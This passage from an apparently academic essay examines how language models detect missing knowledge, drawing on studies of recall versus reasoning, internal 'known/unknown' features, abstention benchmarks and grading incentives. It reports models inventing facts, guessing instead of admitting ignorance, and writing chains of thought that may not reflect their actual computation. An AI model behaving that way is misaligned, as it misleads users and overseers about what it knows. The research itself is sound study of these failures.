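Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use. Their program is extremely slow and doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees also cover only the long run. If someone changed every probability to zero on day 23, the series would still be a logical inductor, so the theory can't guarantee that the probability for a particular statement on a particular day is any good.

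### Finite minds and machines

One might object that these limits are irrelevant to real people and computers. Nobody searches for proofs forever, and people can change their assumptions when they like. A real computer also has finite memory. If it has m bits, it can be in only 2ᵐ states. Without new input, a program that runs for more steps than that must have returned to an earlier state, so it will never finish. In principle, we can therefore tell whether any program on that computer will finish.

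Turing's and Gödel's results don't directly determine what a finite machine can do, so the objection is correct on that point. But checking every possible state of such a machine would take far too much computation. Even 300 bits of memory allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The practical obstacle is usually the amount of computation required, and it can arise even when a question is decidable in principle, as when a truth table has too many rows to fill in.

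Many everyday gaps in knowledge have nothing to do with incompleteness. Finding out whether Ann is Dee's parent, for example, requires a birth certificate, and a stronger theory of arithmetic wouldn't help.

The limits rule out a machine that can always recognize, across all of mathematics, when it could never work out an answer. But a reasoner deciding whether to continue can often manage with an estimate. Like the route planner, it can weigh the expected benefit of more work against the cost. If a proof is worth $100 and another hour of searching costs $20, a 40% chance of finding the proof in that hour is enough to continue, but a 10% chance is not, unless the hour would make later searching more promising. It can therefore be right to stop even though a proof may exist.

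## Stored knowledge, computation and gap signals inside language models

How much a language model computes affects which facts it can recall, so how long to keep working matters for language models too, even with simple facts.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each new token, it passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the one before. The number of layers limits how much the model can compute before it picks a token. But for the next token, it goes through all the layers again and can use results from earlier passes. Writing more tokens before answering therefore gives a model more computation, even if the tokens are meaningless.

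### Facts that a model recalls only after thinking

Google Research tested whether a chain of thought helps with facts that need no derivation. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so better answers in one mode can't come from more stored facts. Without searching the web, the models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. SimpleQA-Verified has realistic questions, about 90% of which ask for a single fact. EntityQuestions has only single-fact questions, built from templates.

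The researchers drew up to 100 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one would be right. All three models did better with reasoning on, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. In some cases the score nearly doubled.

A score that requires only one right answer in 100 attempts can reward guessing. Suppose a model knows only that something happened in one of 20 years, and picks among them at random. Each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, but the chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts is 99%. Google Research reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing types of question with many possible answers. Reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt, where repeated guessing can't help.

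On SimpleQA-Verified, questions that need several steps or some reasoning gained no more from a chain of thought than simple questions did. This suggests that a chain of thought doesn't help by breaking a question into steps, but the comparison is weak evidence by itself because there were few multi-step or reasoning questions.

To test whether extra computation was enough, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode alone did not account for the whole improvement.

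For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model incorrectly answered 2019 with reasoning off. It gave the correct year, 2018, with the long filler, but was wrong again with a single "Let me think."

On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped more as it grew to about 2,000 tokens, then helped less and less. No amount of filler worked as well as a real chain of thought, so the content must matter too.

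Real chains of thought for these questions rarely contain deduction, but they often mention related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked much better than filler of a similar length. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it had listed the kings in order. When the researchers gave it the first nine with reasoning off, it named the tenth. People can sometimes recover a forgotten line of a song in the same way, by starting from the beginning.

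The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be wrong. Google Research had Gemini 2.5 Flash check its own recalled facts with web search, and compared chains of thought that contained only correct facts with chains that contained at least one invented fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of the chains with invented facts. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both invented facts and wrong answers, which would explain some of the gap, but chains with invented facts also did worse than other chains for the same question.

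These results make it harder to say what a model lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash lacks the year for Pennington if it has to answer immediately, but has it after enough filler. Counting steps would make the year a derived result, since reaching it takes many steps. But the year doesn't follow from "Let me think.", so it is more natural to call it a stored fact that is slow to retrieve, like the fact that 91 is not prime. The decline after 2,000 tokens also fits poorly with any definition based on a budget of steps, because such definitions assume that extra steps never reduce what a system can do.

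### Attempts to separate recall from reasoning

If a chain of thought can help with recall, then comparing answers with and without one can't measure reasoning alone. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu make this comparison for 15 models on multiple-choice exam questions. They treat accuracy on immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy after a chain of thought as a measure of reasoning.

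On average, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. This fits the everyday idea that mathematics needs more working out.

A small change in average accuracy can hide large changes in both directions. Qwen 1.5B, one of the smallest models, got 53.9% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 50.0% after a chain of thought. Its answers went from wrong to right on 13.8% of the questions and from right to wrong on 17.7%.

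The assumption behind the method is doubtful even for immediate answers, because a model can derive an answer before it writes its first word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it internally represents Texas and uses that to arrive at Austin, although it also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The route through Texas combines two facts, much as the family program does to find a grandparent.

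Yang and colleagues also looked at whether knowledge retrieval and reasoning happen in different layers. In two of the models, the lower layers behaved similarly whether or not the model was reasoning, and the higher layers differed more. They conclude that retrieval happens mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. But the higher layers are closest to the output, so they might differ just because a model that is about to give an answer will write something different from one that is about to explain its thinking.

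*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum. Its "retrieval" corresponds to returning stored knowledge and its "reasoning" to deriving a result, and most tasks need some of both.

Their results also show that differences between layers are easy to misread. In one model's lower layers, much of the apparent difference between tests depended on how each question ended. The differences shrank when the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question. With or without that word, tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning did not differ significantly on this measure.

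They got a clearer result by trying to predict the right option from three models' internal numbers before the models had written anything. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's numbers and compared its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common option. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best classifier beat this baseline by 69 points on a test of science facts, but by only 11 on a mathematics test. For the other two models, it barely beat the baseline on either reasoning test.

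This is roughly what we would expect if a recalled answer is available before the model starts writing and a derived one is not. But the two kinds of test sometimes gave similar results. Qwen's advantage was 22 points on a test of biomedical facts and 18 on a test of logic, which fits a continuum better than a sharp division. A classifier can also fail when the answer is present, because the model may encode it in a way that a simple classifier can't read. Wang and colleagues did not change the internal numbers, so they make no claim about what causes the models' answers.

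### A core without the facts

If knowledge and reasoning were separable, one could try to build a model that had mostly reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, proposed this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy thinks that a model learning to predict internet text picks up a huge number of facts and, separately, develops general methods for solving problems. He suspects that the facts hold models back by encouraging them to rely on memory, so he wants to remove much of this knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

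Karpathy guesses that a core could work well with about a billion weights, while the leading models at the time had about a trillion. The core might have to look up the answer to a factual question, but "it knows that it doesn't know".

A core with no facts would not need that ability, because it could look everything up. But Karpathy thinks a model needs some basic knowledge, since it can't think properly if it is always looking things up. A core that keeps some facts has to tell which ones it lacks. Suppose a task requires 100 facts, the core has stored 80 of them, and each lookup takes two seconds. Looking up everything would take 200 seconds, and looking up only the missing facts would take 40. If the core wrongly treated five missing facts as known, skipping those lookups would save another ten seconds, but it would probably get those five wrong.

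The core would also have to identify what to look up. A medical assistant that had never learned about blood types would not search for a patient's blood type, however good its search engine was. So individual facts are easier to move out of a model than the concepts it needs to look them up.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that carrying extra information uses computing power, but doubts that knowledge is a hindrance or that anyone can fully separate it from intelligence. The blogger adds that someone equally smart in the abstract who knew far less would be "kind of dumb" in practice.

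Studies of existing models give each side some support. Wang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family had a more consistent advantage in knowledge than in reasoning, and that some small models already reasoned competitively. This suggests that much of a large model's size goes into storing facts. But Yang and colleagues found that small models were much more likely to abandon a right answer after a chain of thought. Llama 1B abandoned 52.6% of its right answers, while Llama 70B abandoned only 7.2%. They suggest that models with more knowledge introduce fewer false facts while they reason. If so, a core might reason badly for lack of facts, unless it looked them up. The small models in this comparison could not look facts up and were not built as cognitive cores, so the comparison is not a direct test of Karpathy's idea.

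### Whether language models reason at all

All of this assumes that language models reason as well as store knowledge. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what they do. Common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, but he argues that a language model only reproduces statistical patterns from its training text.

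Højer describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state, here the text that the model can take into account at one time. Training pushes the model to give likely continuations a high probability, but nothing forces its output to follow logic, so it might answer the same question differently after a trivial change of wording.

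One can measure how closely a model follows a logical rule, such as "from *A* and *if A then B*, conclude *B*", by finding the smallest number δ such that the model always gives the valid conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. A perfectly logical system would have a δ of 0. Højer thinks researchers should study properties like this and call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense.

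Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee consistency. But describing a model as a Markov process doesn't show that it can't reason, because the same description fits any computer with a finite memory, including one doing long division. McDermott's objection to Block applies here, since a list of states and what follows them doesn't specify how a system gets from one to the next. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads only 1,000 tokens at a time could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different texts. Its billions of weights can't hold a separate entry for each one, so it must compute most of its responses from pieces it reuses across many texts.

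In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because a model's training began with predicting tokens, it can do nothing else. They also note that people fail some of the same tests that language models fail. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and language models show a similar bias.

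Whether models reason depends partly on the definition, as it did for the forward-chaining program. If models have no beliefs, which is controversial, they probably fail Boghossian's Taking Condition. Millière and Buckner also describe less demanding accounts, including one that focuses on whether a system applies the same procedure regardless of the subject. A system that can infer *B* from *A* and *if A then B*, whatever *A* and *B* are, has such a procedure, while one that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has learned something about those particular words.

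There is evidence that models can learn general procedures. In one study that Millière and Buckner discuss, researchers trained a small model on programs in which variables refer to other variables, such as "b = 5, a = b". The model first used shallow shortcuts, but later learned a method for following these chains that did not depend on the particular variables or values. The evidence from ordinary language models is less clear. Some have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it.

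New mathematics is a different kind of evidence. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers discuss how to interpret such successes.

One of them, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, accepts that the models work but thinks they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". He hypothesizes that the chain of thought makes the model more likely to produce useful text, as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, but does not describe any reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the model reasons as a person would. He also argues that earlier studies of models' failures exposed a quirk of training that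 newer models no longer have.

Several findings support Kambhampati's doubts about written chains of thought. His group replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Another group found that between 30% and 60% of the steps that some models wrote had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Google Research's results with filler are also consistent with his doubts. But all these findings concern whether the written steps describe what a model does, and a model could still be working something out in its layers while writing something else.

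The unit distance result shows that models can reason in the minimal sense. Nobody had solved the problem, so the model could not have stored a solution. The school method of multiplication combines stored pieces into something new, and its answers count as derived. The same applies to models' results, even if models may produce them by stitching together retrieved pieces, as Kambhampati thinks. Researchers still disagree about how general and reliable the models' methods are, which matters a great deal to anyone who can't check the answers.

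### Features for known and unknown names

A reasoning model might still have no representation of what it lacks, and its written steps are unreliable evidence of whether it has one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of missing knowledge inside models instead. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break down the numbers in a layer into a few "features" from a large set. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

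The researchers asked Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that, in all four categories, were active on most names of one kind and few of the other. The features that best met this test were in the middle layers. One was active on names such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "20 Angry Men".

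To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers strengthened them while the models answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it slightly less likely to decline, and led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. When the researchers prevented the model from using the "unknown" feature, it declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

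The researchers had found these features in a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, which is when it learns to decline. So the model already had a signal that distinguished known from unknown names, and it seems to have learned to use that signal during the later training.

The "unknown" feature also affects recall, unlike an empty search result, which appears only after a search has failed. Some later parts of the model attend back to a name and collect facts about it. Strengthening the feature makes them attend less to the name, even if the model has learned a lot about it.

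The features had less effect on what the model wrote about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the smaller model if it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features moved its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. A signal can therefore make a model decline to answer without making its statements about its own knowledge accurate.

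### A familiar name and a missing fact

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that Claude's default behavior is to decline to answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism seems to work like this:

1. The format of a conversation with a user activates features for being unable to answer.
2. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for that name suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.
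3. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses them, and the model declines.

This works well when a model that recognizes a name also knows the fact in question, but fails when it doesn't know the fact. When asked to name a paper by a particular researcher, Claude recognized the researcher's name and made up an answer instead of declining. People make a similar mistake when a familiar question makes them feel that they know the answer.

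Claude's default resembles the closed-world assumption, under which a program answers "no" unless it finds a proof. Claude declines to answer unless it finds a reason to, but that reason is only a familiar name, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that draws on more than the name. They measured it in a chatbot version of Gemma after the model had processed the whole question and just before it began its answer. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So the model may be using a general concept of the unknown when it is about to make a mistake.

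### Models that predict what they know

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The estimates were good for the kinds of question used in training, but this ability only partly carried over to new kinds.

Such estimates are still not fully reliable. Wang and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models' uncertainty was poorly calibrated, or models relied too much on memory or retrieved text because they misjudged what they knew. This is compatible with the finding that recent leading models can use their confidence to make decisions, since even a poorly calibrated estimate can be useful.

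A model's confidence is also difficult to measure. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Keeling and Street that all three main methods are unreliable. One can ask the model for a number, but its reply is partly random. One can ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree, but the level of agreement depends on settings that the user controls. Or one can look at the probabilities of the model's next tokens, but these are probabilities of words, not the model's confidence in its answer. For example, a model that is certain about the capital of France might give a 60% probability to beginning with "Paris" and 40% to beginning with "The".

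Google Research's results add another difficulty, because a model's prediction about whether it can answer a question needs to specify how long it will reason. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had predicted that it couldn't give the year for Pennington, the prediction would have been right with reasoning off and wrong with reasoning on.

Models that can recognize a right answer may also fail to notice when it is missing. Wang and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions and replaced the right option with "none of the above". All six models tested became much less accurate. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference, so the option's presence alone didn't explain the drop. The models often chose a wrong answer instead of "none of the above", and writing a chain of thought only partly solved the problem.

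### Signals or represented gaps?

The features for known and unknown names are clearly gap signals. Whether they also represent gaps depends on what counts as representation. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many philosophers accept: an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. The state must also be able to be wrong, which requires some account of what it is supposed to track. If an error seems to come from such a state, researchers can correct the state and see whether the error disappears.

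The name features meet the first two conditions, since they vary with whether the model knows a name, and changing them changes whether it answers. It is less clear what they represent. When Claude made up an answer about the researcher's paper, these features had suppressed its tendency to decline. They were wrong if they represent "I can answer this question", but if they represent "this name is familiar", they were right and the mistake was using them to decide whether to answer.

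The second interpretation fits the evidence better, because the features respond to names and a represented gap concerns a particular question. A test could separate the two by asking a model to name a paper by various researchers, and varying both whether the name is familiar and whether the answer is available:

| Researcher's name | Is a paper available to the model? | A name signal would register | A represented gap would register |
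|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Yes, from memory | A familiar name | Nothing missing |
| Familiar | No | A familiar name | A missing paper |
| Unfamiliar | Yes, the prompt mentions one | An unfamiliar name | Nothing missing |
| Unfamiliar | No | An unfamiliar name | A missing paper |

The second and third rows matter most because the two accounts disagree there. Even if a state followed the last column, it would still have to differ from the state for a different gap, such as a missing birthplace. Otherwise it might indicate only that something is unknown, as the feature that predicts wrong answers may do.

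A represented gap would also have to guide what the model does next. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a method that could test this. Researchers insert the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and ask the model about its own state. In some situations, models notice the insertion and correctly name the concept. Researchers could similarly record the pattern that appears when a model lacks someone's birthplace, insert it while the model works on a task with nothing missing, and give the model a search tool. If the model then searched for a birthplace, but didn't when they inserted a pattern from a question about a birthplace it knew, this would be good evidence of a represented gap. If it only became more likely to decline, the pattern would probably be just a signal.

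## Whether training models to reason helps them notice missing information

Researchers can also test models without looking inside them, by asking questions that can't be answered from the information given and counting how often the responses point this out. If models detect missing knowledge through reasoning, those trained to reason should do better on such questions than similar models without that training.

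In a common method of training models to reason, a model writes a chain of thought and an answer to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks the answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make chains that lead to correct answers more likely. Since the problems normally have answers, this doesn't directly teach a model to notice missing information. If models got better at noticing it anyway, that would be good evidence that keeping track of gaps in information is part of reasoning.

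### Fewer admissions after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight, so a model that names a dose is guessing. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal taste. A response counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for the dog's weight.

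The datasets also include answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that this prevents a model from doing well by abstaining every time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with the reasoning models that developers made by training them further. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training, and often made up the missing information. The training had still made one of them, s1.1, better at the questions that did have answers.

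Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not help it notice missing information. The researchers capped its reasoning at five lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With higher caps, it got more answerable questions right, but its abstention rate did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

They also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. In the first two stages, it learned from example responses and from people's preferences, and it got better at abstaining on most kinds of question. In the last stage, training rewarded it for correct answers and for following instructions that a program could check, and it got worse at abstaining. But on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, so reasoning training can't be the only cause of the decline.

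One weakness of the comparison is that it capped the reasoning models at 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so they may sometimes have had to answer before working out that something was missing. If that were the main problem, though, lower caps should have made abstention worse, and they didn't.

Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response was an abstention, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Random mistakes by the judge wouldn't explain the drop, because they would make it look smaller. For example, if the judge mislabeled 12% of responses from every model and abstention really fell from 70% to 50%, the measured rate would fall from about 65% to 50%. A bigger concern is that the sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, and the judge might make different mistakes on reasoning models' answers. Also, the main comparison covers only two pairs of models,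 and results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

### Results from 2026

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* repeats the comparison with six pairs of models, most of them newer. This time the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reverse was true of the ordinary models.

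The researchers conclude that reasoning training caused this difference, but some of it could come from better answers rather than worse abstention. If training raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 80% and left abstention at 60%, the two would differ by 20 points, even though the model noticed missing information as often as before.

The researchers also tested people on 24 of the questions and analyzed the responses of 83 participants. People were better at abstaining than any of the reasoning models. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

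In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured how often models abstain from answering, using models that can either reason first or answer immediately with the same weights. They wrote 300 questions about things added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025 and 700 about older features, and checked whether the models might have learned about the newer additions in training. Without access to documents, 8 of the 13 models abstained significantly less often with reasoning on, by 14 percentage points on average, and none abstained significantly more often. This comparison is cleaner, but it measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of being trained to reason.

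One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the correct answer is 4. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0. The model again made the closed-world assumption, treating an item it couldn't find in its knowledge as nonexistent.

Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as abstention. When they do include them, their finding about reasoning changes, because reasoning had mostly turned admissions of ignorance into denials. I think they are right to exclude denials, since someone who reads that the armor doesn't exist will not look it up. But a denial suggests that the model registered something unfamiliar. Reasoning may have left that signal intact but led the model to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

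Giving models five passages from an older copy of the game's wiki raised their average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. With these passages, the effect of reasoning varied from model to model. When models could also judge whether the passages were sufficient and request more, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model first wrote that it had no information about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Koriat's model predicts similar mistakes in people, because their feeling of knowing grows with how much comes to mind, whether or not it is relevant.

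Newer and larger models were not significantly better at admitting ignorance than older and smaller ones. Still, many of the models in these studies are small, so the strongest models may not behave the same way.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model that gives the dog's owner a dose may have noticed that the weight was missing and answered anyway. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the chains of thought as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty. By itself, this is weak evidence that the models noticed what was missing, because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself even when nothing is missing.

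To study the difference more closely, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked information or had some other flaw. They told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models gave that reply on only 17% to 54% of the problems. On the others, they either invented what they needed, such as a shipping charge, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For example, one problem used the symbol ⊗ for an undefined operation, and a model kept rereading the sentence that introduced the symbol.

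The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it correctly replied "I don't know" at least once. But the researchers interrupted at every "wait", so the models had many chances to say it by luck. Models could also often explain what was wrong with a problem, but the researchers had asked them why it was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

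In their other test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations, rather than its written output, whether a problem was answerable. The classifiers' accuracy rose during the chain of thought and was above 80% by the end for most models. This gives the original prediction some support, since it suggests that signals of missing information get stronger as a model reasons. However, each classifier averaged its estimates over everything the model had written so far, so it may have improved partly because it had more to average.

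Liu and colleagues built a program that monitors this signal and steers the model towards abstaining when the signal is strong enough. With this program, Qwen3-14B abstained on 78% of the flawed problems instead of 54%, while its accuracy on sound problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. The information was therefore available inside the model, but the added program put it to use, so the information looks more like a gap signal than a represented gap.

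Some chains of thought come closer to representing a gap. In the study of six pairs, the reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of the chain and then kept writing. If a problem left out the number of students on a campus, for example, a model might estimate a typical number and calculate with that. Such a model seems to have represented the gap and used it to choose its next step. Its only failure was not telling the user, so tests of abstention can miss gaps that a model has represented.

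*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan robots' actions by showing them pictures and giving them 6,069 instructions that they should not carry out, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup or fetching a rubber duck that wasn't there. The best model held back on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, on 16.5%. With better prompts, the Google model reached 93.6%. Since a prompt doesn't improve how well a model interprets a picture, the model could probably have noticed many of these problems from the start. But every instruction called for holding back, so a prompt that made the model refuse everything would have scored even higher.

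These results don't refute the most plausible version of the necessity claim, which concerns the question a reasoner is working on. A model that invents the dog's weight may represent "How much should the owner give her?" as open until it has an answer, and overlook only that the answer depends on something it wasn't told. Tests of abstention don't show whether a model can reason without any such open question. They do count against the stronger claim that a reasoner always recognizes when it lacks a fact its answer depends on.

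### Asking for the missing fact

Some evidence also supports the prediction. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, used conversations in which one person tells another what to build out of blocks. They gave models the builder's role and counted the models' questions. Llama 2 13B, an older model, asked 276 questions when it answered directly, 303 when prompted to think step by step, and 327 when the prompt included a worked example. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a reasoning model, asked 354.

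Relevant questions were much rarer. The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to objects, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. Llama 2 asked about none of them without step-by-step thinking and about three with the worked example, but the builder in that example notices an ambiguity and asks about it, so Llama 2 may have copied this. DeepSeek-R1 also asked about three, and the top scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, asked about five. Madge and colleagues group Llama 3.3 70B with the reasoning models, but Kirichenko and colleagues used it as one of their ordinary baseline models. The study therefore provides little evidence that reasoning training helps.

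The human builders didn't ask about any of the 16. They usually guessed what the other person meant, placed the blocks, and fixed any mistakes later. That can be more efficient than asking when a mistake affects only a few blocks, so someone who asks few questions may still have noticed the gaps.

A stricter test is to have the model identify the missing fact. QuestBench, one of the datasets in the study of six pairs, includes school mathematics problems from which its designers removed one quantity. Suppose a baker fills three trays with rolls and sells 20. How many rolls are left? If each tray holds n rolls, the answer is 3n − 20, which is 10 if n is 10 and 16 if n is 12. Both answers fit the problem, so it has a derivation gap, which the value of n would fill.

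The easiest way to discover that a problem is missing information is to start solving it. Someone who tries to multiply three by the number of rolls on a tray will notice that they don't have that number. This supports the narrower form of the exclusivity claim, that establishing a derivation gap takes reasoning. It also suggests that people should finish sooner when a number is missing, because they can stop as soon as they need it. In the human study, participants took slightly less time on the unanswerable mathematics problems, though the difference was barely detectable.

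### When guessing pays

If models often notice gaps but answer anyway, one likely reason is that their training rewards them for answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

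Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. Answering then earns an average of p − c(1 − p), which is more than zero only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer, gives 0 for no answer and deducts 3 for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 75%. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold rises to 90%. A test designer who wants models to answer only above a confidence level t can set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

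Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions, and both know the answers to 60. On the other 40, the first guesses and is right a quarter of the time, while the second abstains. With ordinary grading, the first scores 70 and the second 60. If each wrong answer is penalized 3 points, the first loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and scores −20, while the second still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks graded answers as simply right or wrong. They propose that test designers add penalties for wrong answers and state them in the instructions, to make clear how confident a model should be before it answers.

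Reasoning training often uses the same kind of grading. If every problem has an answer and only right answers earn a reward, a model gains nothing by abstaining. This would explain why Tülu 3 abstained less after its last stage of training, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If models learn guessing as a habit, it would also explain why they guess even when instructed not to.

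On this account, low abstention rates are a poor measure of how well a model tracks what it lacks, because even a model that knew its own uncertainty perfectly would guess on an ordinary test. A test that asked for probabilities and scored them suitably would reward the model for reporting its uncertainty honestly.

### Training models to keep track of gaps

If incentives are the problem, changing them should help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* tests this by training four small reasoning models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The reward for each response is:

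r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its chain of thought, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. The last term penalizes a model for continuing after it has identified the gap. If a model identifies the gap in its tenth sentence, writes 30 more and then abstains, its reward is 0.625. If it instead abstains after its twelfth sentence, its reward is about 0.92.

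After this training, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%), and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Their chains of thought were 44% shorter. A simpler reward that ignored length also increased abstention. Three of the four models noticed the missing information at about the same point in the chain as before, so the training seems to have mainly changed what they did after noticing it. The result is useful evidence about incentives, but it has little bearing on whether reasoning requires a model to represent what information is missing.

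Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, trained small models to recognize when more thinking won't help. They first paused models partway through a problem and let each continue eight times from the same point. If any attempt succeeded, more thinking could help, but if all eight failed, the model probably lacked some knowledge. This is only an estimate, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time.

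Small models often wrote "wait" or "hmm", but pausing to reconsider helped them less than it helped larger models. At points where all eight attempts had failed, a relevant hint helped much more than a prompt to double-check.

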